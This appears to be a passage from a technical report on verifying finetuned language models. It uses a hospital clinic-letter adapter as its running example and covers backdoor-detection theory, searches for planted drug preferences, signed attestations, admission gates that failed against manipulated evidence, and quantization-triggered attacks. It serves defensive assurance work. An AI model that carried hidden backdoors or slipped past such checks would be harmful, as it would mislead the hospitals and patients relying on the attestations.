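Even much better methods would miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build a backdoored model that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Their proofs concern classifiers, such as a program that approves or refuses loans, and depend on what the tester can see.

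An attacker can give any classifier a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input. A valid signature changes the decision. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, because that would amount to forging a signature. A recipient who holds the weights might still spot the added check, since this argument assumes black-box access.

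A tester with white-box access sees the weights and the training data too. The proof for this case covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Detecting the tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe are hard, such as finding faint structure in high-dimensional noise.

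A verifier who replays a run with random numbers that the publisher supplied would reproduce the backdoor and report a match. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that either the verifier should supply the numbers or the publisher should prove it drew them properly.

Neither proof covers an ordinary finetune of a language model whose weights the recipient holds. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, but only if the publisher then obfuscates the model (rewrites it so that nobody can see how it works). The proof relies on a very strong cryptographic tool, indistinguishability obfuscation. A publisher who uploads an ordinary adapter does not obfuscate it. Khilar also lists newer proofs for image models and other deep networks, one of which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing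 power. All of them assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows, however, that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples can't install a backdoor whose trigger is too hard for anyone to learn. Suppose *V*(*x*) is 1 when input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains the model on inputs labelled by *V*, and the finished model has to behave differently when *V*(*x*) = 1, so the training procedure must have learned *V* from those inputs. A defender with as many examples labelled by *V* can run the same procedure and learn it too.

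A full replay with honest random numbers would bring the clinic-letter adapter close to this case, because it would rule out direct editing of the weights. Even then, the hospital group couldn't use Kaneko's result to find the backdoor, because it would need labelled examples that do and don't trigger it, and it has none. The theorem rules out cryptographic protection for this kind of backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed.

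No one has yet proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language-model finetune can stay hidden from someone who has the weights, but no current method is sure to find one either.

### What a verifier may write after a clean search

Haselhorst and colleagues write that "a clean result is not a proof of absence." How much a clean result shows depends on how often the method finds the behaviour when it is present. Suppose the hospital group thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind Bulut planted. If the model is a full finetune and Bulut's reviewer passes it, the chance falls to about 1.7%. If it is an adapter like those Bulut tested, the chance stays at about 10%, because the reviewer missed every one that was backdoored.

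Published detection rates for other models are a poor guide to the clinic-letter adapter, but the verifier can measure its own detection rate. A training run of this size takes about 2 GPU-hours, so 40 test adapters would take about 80 GPU-hours. The verifier could train 20 on clean letters and 20 on letters with a planted preference for some drug, then apply the same search to all of them without knowing which is which. If it found all 20 planted preferences, it could say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 86% of preferences like these.

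The verifier could then write: "We compared this adapter with its base using Diff Mining on 1,000 consultation notes and found no unexplained drug names. The same search found 18 of 20 planted drug preferences and raised one false alarm on 20 clean adapters." The statement should also give the hashes of both models, the settings, and the kinds of backdoor that the verifier planted. It should not say that the adapter is free of backdoors or other hidden behaviour, because the detection rate of 18 out of 20 does not measure how well the search finds other kinds of trigger or effect.

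The planted preferences also have to be as rare in the training data as the ones the group is worried about. If the verifier put them in 5% of the letters, its figures don't apply to an adapter trained on 20,000 letters of which 200 (1%) were altered.

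## Writing an attestation for one finetuned model

Suppose the clinic-letter company and a testing laboratory have checked version 1.0 of the adapter, and the results are spread across a model card, a lab report and several emails. An attestation would put the results in one signed record that links each result to the files it describes.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests writing each entry in the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The recipient decides whether to trust A, checks the signature, and trusts A less in future if the claim turns out to be false. This tells the hospital group whom to blame for a false claim, but each entry also needs evidence and instructions for repeating the check so that the group can discover that a claim is false.

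### Rewriting three sentences from the card

The draft card describes the adapter as "based on" a named 8-billion-parameter model. That name may cover several releases, so the company should write, "We trained this adapter on the base files with hash b27c." The group can confirm in seconds that it has those files. But unless someone replays the run, the group has to trust that the company trained on them, because a separate adapter file contains no base weights for a lineage test to compare.

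If the attestation says "trained only on de-identified letters", an exact replay of the finetuning run can establish that no other data was used, but someone has to read letters to check that they are de-identified. If readers find no identifying details in 300 letters chosen at random, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the letters, or 200 of the 20,000, contain any.

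The claim "retains the safety of the base model" is too vague to test, and the company's own results count against it. The company should publish the counts: 480 refusals out of 500 for the base model and 455 out of 500 for the finetune. To keep the word "retains", it has to choose an acceptable drop before testing. The finetune would fail a limit of 3 percentage points, because the drop could plausibly be as large as 7.4 points.

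### The finished attestation

The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. Hash 4f1a identifies the adapter's manifest, b27c the base model, and d903 the training letters. The other three identify test records, which hold the prompts, settings, answers and verdicts.

| Claim | Files | Evidence | Who checked | How to repeat the check | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Version 1.0 consists of the files in manifest 4f1a and runs on base b27c at 16 bits." | 4f1a, b27c | Signed manifest; the base developer's hashes | Hospital group | Hash the files and check the signature and signer | Whether the model works or is safe |
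| "Training base b27c on letters d903 with the recorded settings produces exactly this adapter." | 4f1a, b27c, d903 | Full replay with matching hashes | Laboratory, on its own computer at the company's office | Rerun all 1,875 steps on the same GPU model and software | Harmful letters in the declared set; faults in the base |
| "Two readers found no names, addresses, birth dates or patient numbers in 300 random letters." | d903 | Signed list of the letters they read | Laboratory | Read a new random sample | Most of the other letters; patients with recognisable rare illnesses |
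| "The adapter refused 455 of 500 harmful requests and the base refused 480, according to the recorded judge." | 4f1a, b27c, e55b | All answers and verdicts | Company, then laboratory | Rerun the record or draw new requests from the same source | Other languages and attacks |
| "The recorded judge found no invented medicine in letters from 3,000 heart-clinic notes." | 4f1a, b27c, 61f8 | All letters and verdicts | Company, then laboratory | Rerun the record or use new heart-clinic notes | Other departments; failure rates below about 0.1%; errors the judge misses |
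| "Diff Mining on 1,000 notes found no unexplained drug names. It found 18 of 20 planted preferences and flagged 1 of 20 clean adapters." | 4f1a, b27c, 90ac | Ranked words for all 41 adapters | Laboratory | Rerun the search with the recorded settings | Rarer preferences; other triggers and effects |
| "The clinics had the right to share these letters." | d903 | None: taken on trust | Nobody | Ask the clinics for their agreements | Everything beyond the company's word |

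The hospital group can repeat the file check and the refusal test itself. Unless the company gives it access, it can't repeat the replay or read the training letters, so it relies on the laboratory for the claims that depend on them.

### How much evidence to ask for

A model that drafts appointment reminders needs less evidence than one whose clinical letters are sent without anyone reading them first. The table gives three levels of evidence, and each includes the checks from the levels above it. The costs are rough estimates for this adapter.

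| Level of evidence | Cost to publisher | Cost to recipient or its laboratory | Failures it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files and repeated tests | Minutes to sign; about 2 GPU-hours of tests; staff time to write prompts and read answers | About the same again to repeat the tests | Swapped files, impostors, invented scores, common errors on the tested tasks |
| Plus a lineage test and a search of the weight change | Little, if the adapter is a separate file | About 80 GPU-hours to train 40 test adapters; an analyst's time | A false base in a merged release, undeclared ancestors of the base, planted preferences like those in the trial |
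| Plus a full or private replay | About 19 gigabytes of saved states; supervised access to the letters or secured hardware | 2 to 24 GPU-hours for an open replay; more for a private one | Undeclared training data, edited weights, false training settings |

If a GPU costs $3 an hour, computing costs about $240 for the search and at most $72 for the open replay. Paying the people who prepare the records, supervise access and interpret the results would cost far more.

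If a doctor reads and signs each letter, signed files and repeated tests may be enough. The group should add the search when someone, such as a drug manufacturer, could profit from a hidden preference. If letters go out unread, the group should also insist on a replay and have someone look for odd patterns in the training letters, because a replay would not reveal them.

CoSAI also describes three levels, but with different criteria. The first requires signed files, the second adds signed links between models, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against a policy. A publisher could reach the third level without anyone outside the company repeating any of the tests.

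### Existing formats for the claims

Each row of the attestation can become one in-toto statement, with a subject, a predicate and a predicate type that identifies the kind of claim (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). For the refusal test, the subject is the adapter's hash, the predicate type identifies the statement as a test result, and the predicate holds the counts and the hashes of the base and the test record. The statement goes inside a signed envelope. *Sentry* (2025) shows how a Sigstore bundle adds the certificate or public key that a recipient needs to check the signature.

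Some of the types already exist. Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists one for test results, and SLSA's provenance type could hold the training record. The laboratory could define its own type for the weight search. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* shows that cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, accepts custom types, though other people's software can't process a custom type until someone adds support for it.

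Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, has a record type for training data. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) explains that a publisher lists its datasets and marks the list "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Sourcelume doesn't check whether the entries are true.

The laboratory can also publish a verdict without the confidential evidence behind it. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a record with the file's hash, the verifier, the time, the policy and either "PASSED" or "FAILED". Several hospitals could rely on that record without seeing a patient's letter. They would still need to read the policy, because "PASSED" could mean the laboratory had checked only the signature.

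### Gates that refuse a model

Tan and colleagues call their automatic check a promotion gate. It would quarantine a model that has no identified signer and uses a file format that can run code, and it would list what the publisher has to supply. Working gates exist for simpler rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes one that rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence.

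In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tried nine manipulations and faults on a gate that checked only signatures, and it stopped three. It accepted expired results, evidence from a different deployment, and a pass that the model's own team had signed. A stricter gate stopped eight of them by requiring an authorised signer for each check, matching hashes for every declared input, the right deployment and policy, and an unexpired pass. These checks took about 42 microseconds per record.

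Neither gate detected a change to an undeclared input. To see how often inputs go undeclared, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public data pipelines that rerun a step only when a declared input changes. In 3.3% of saved changes, a pipeline would have reused a result even though its code or settings had changed. A manual check of 40 cases suggested that about a third of these changes could have altered the result.

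In January 2024, for example, the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected a line in the script that evaluates its valuation model. The office's pipeline didn't list that script as an input, so it would have kept the old evaluation after the correction. Automatically adding imported code to the listed inputs reduced the share of changes for which the pipelines reused outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%. The clinic-letter test records should therefore include hashes of the scoring script and all the code it imports.

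### What voids the statement

A change to the model can invalidate some rows and leave others true.

| Change | Still valid | Needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained adapter | Results for the base alone; the reading of the letters, if they are the same | Everything about the adapter |
| New quantization | The replay of the original adapter | File hashes, behavioural tests, weight search |
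| New chat template or system prompt | The replay; the weight search, if it used plain text | File hashes, behavioural tests |
| New engine version | File hashes, the replay | Behavioural tests |

A new quantization is also hard to trace back to the original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything a third party would need to recreate its quantized file exactly. For example, the GGUF format has no field for the software build.

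Liu and Tsai reproduced the weights in seven of eight files from four repositories, bit for bit, on ordinary PC processors. To do this, they supplied two details missing from the cards, the number of bits the publisher had used for each matrix and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They also needed the publisher's own calibration file, which identifies the most important weights for the quantizer. When they recomputed that file from the same text, the result differed slightly and changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

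A company that quantizes its model should sign a record of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the software build. The hospital group could then check where the quantized file came from. The group would still have to repeat the behavioural tests, because even an honest quantization could trigger an attack. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which a model behaves normally until someone quantizes it.

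### A proposal to sign the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for every stage from the training data to each answer. The weights record contains a hash of the data record, the deployment record contains a hash of the weights record, and so on. Each answer would carry a signature over hashes of the prompt, the answer and the deployed weights, so a hospital could trace a letter back to the model that the provider says wrote it.

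This is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It is not an IETF standard. The March version is labelled "work in progress" and expired on 2 October 2026, though Liu and Tsai cite an August revision.

The March draft excludes behavioural checks, so it could not include most of the clinic-letter attestation. Its weights record also has no field for a parent model, which a finetune's record needs. The draft also contains claims that a signature can't verify. For example, in its sample data record, the publisher sets a field to "true" to state that all the data is licensed.

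A provider that signs its own answers could sign an answer from the wrong model. A cryptographic proof of which model answered a prompt would prevent this, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for such a proof.

### Who may sign, and how to withdraw a claim

The company should sign the file list and the training record, since it made both. The laboratory should sign the tests it ran, and the clinics could sign a statement that they had the right to share the letters. The hospital group's gate then needs a list of the signers it accepts for each claim, so that the company can't approve its own safety test. Duddu and colleagues apply the same rule to programs in secured hardware, where the verifier accepts from each program only the kind of result it is approved to report.

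A laboratory that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. The hospital group could choose the laboratory itself and share the cost with other hospitals. The attestation should name whoever paid. The contract should also require the company to disclose every outside test it commissioned. Otherwise, the company could hire three laboratories and publish only the best result.

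A signature stays valid even after someone discovers that the signed claim is false. Each statement therefore needs an expiry date, and the signer needs to keep a list of withdrawn statements. The gate should check that list when the hospital installs the model and regularly afterward. If the laboratory finds a bug in its judge, it can withdraw the refusal result without withdrawing the replay.

Under Sharif's draft, a provider whose key is stolen removes the key from its public list and publishes a signed notice, and recipients must then reject answers signed with that key. But this procedure covers only the keys that sign answers, and the draft gives no way to withdraw a false statement about training data.

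### Burden and false confidence

Small publishers may refuse to do all this. Only about 6% of the Llama finetunes that Han and Takahashi collected had cards documenting their method, task, data and safety, even though writing such a card is much less work than writing an attestation. If hospitals accepted only models with a full replay, they might end up buying from a few large companies whose models were better documented but no safer.

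In CoSAI's paper, NVIDIA reports that adding signing to its publishing process was "seamless". This is weak evidence that a two-person company would find it easy, because NVIDIA has a large engineering staff and helped write the signing standard. However, the company can leave most of the work to software and the hospital group. Software can record the settings and sign the files, and the group can run the behavioural tests and the weight search on its own if it has the adapter. The replay is harder to hand over, because only the company can give a verifier access to its letters. The group should therefore ask for a replay only when the stakes justify it, and should help pay for it.

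A badge could also make people trust the model too much. A busy hospital manager who sees "PASSED" may not read the list of things the laboratory didn't check. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed provenance or a component inventory as proof that a system is safe.

Stating the exclusions beside each claim helps only if people read them, so the group can also make the gate enforce the exclusions. For example, if the medicine test used only heart-clinic notes, the gate could allow the model in the heart clinic and block it in the children's ward until someone has tested it there. The company also shouldn't get an overall badge, because a doctor couldn't learn from a single grade both that the files are authentic and that the model refuses fewer harmful requests than its base.
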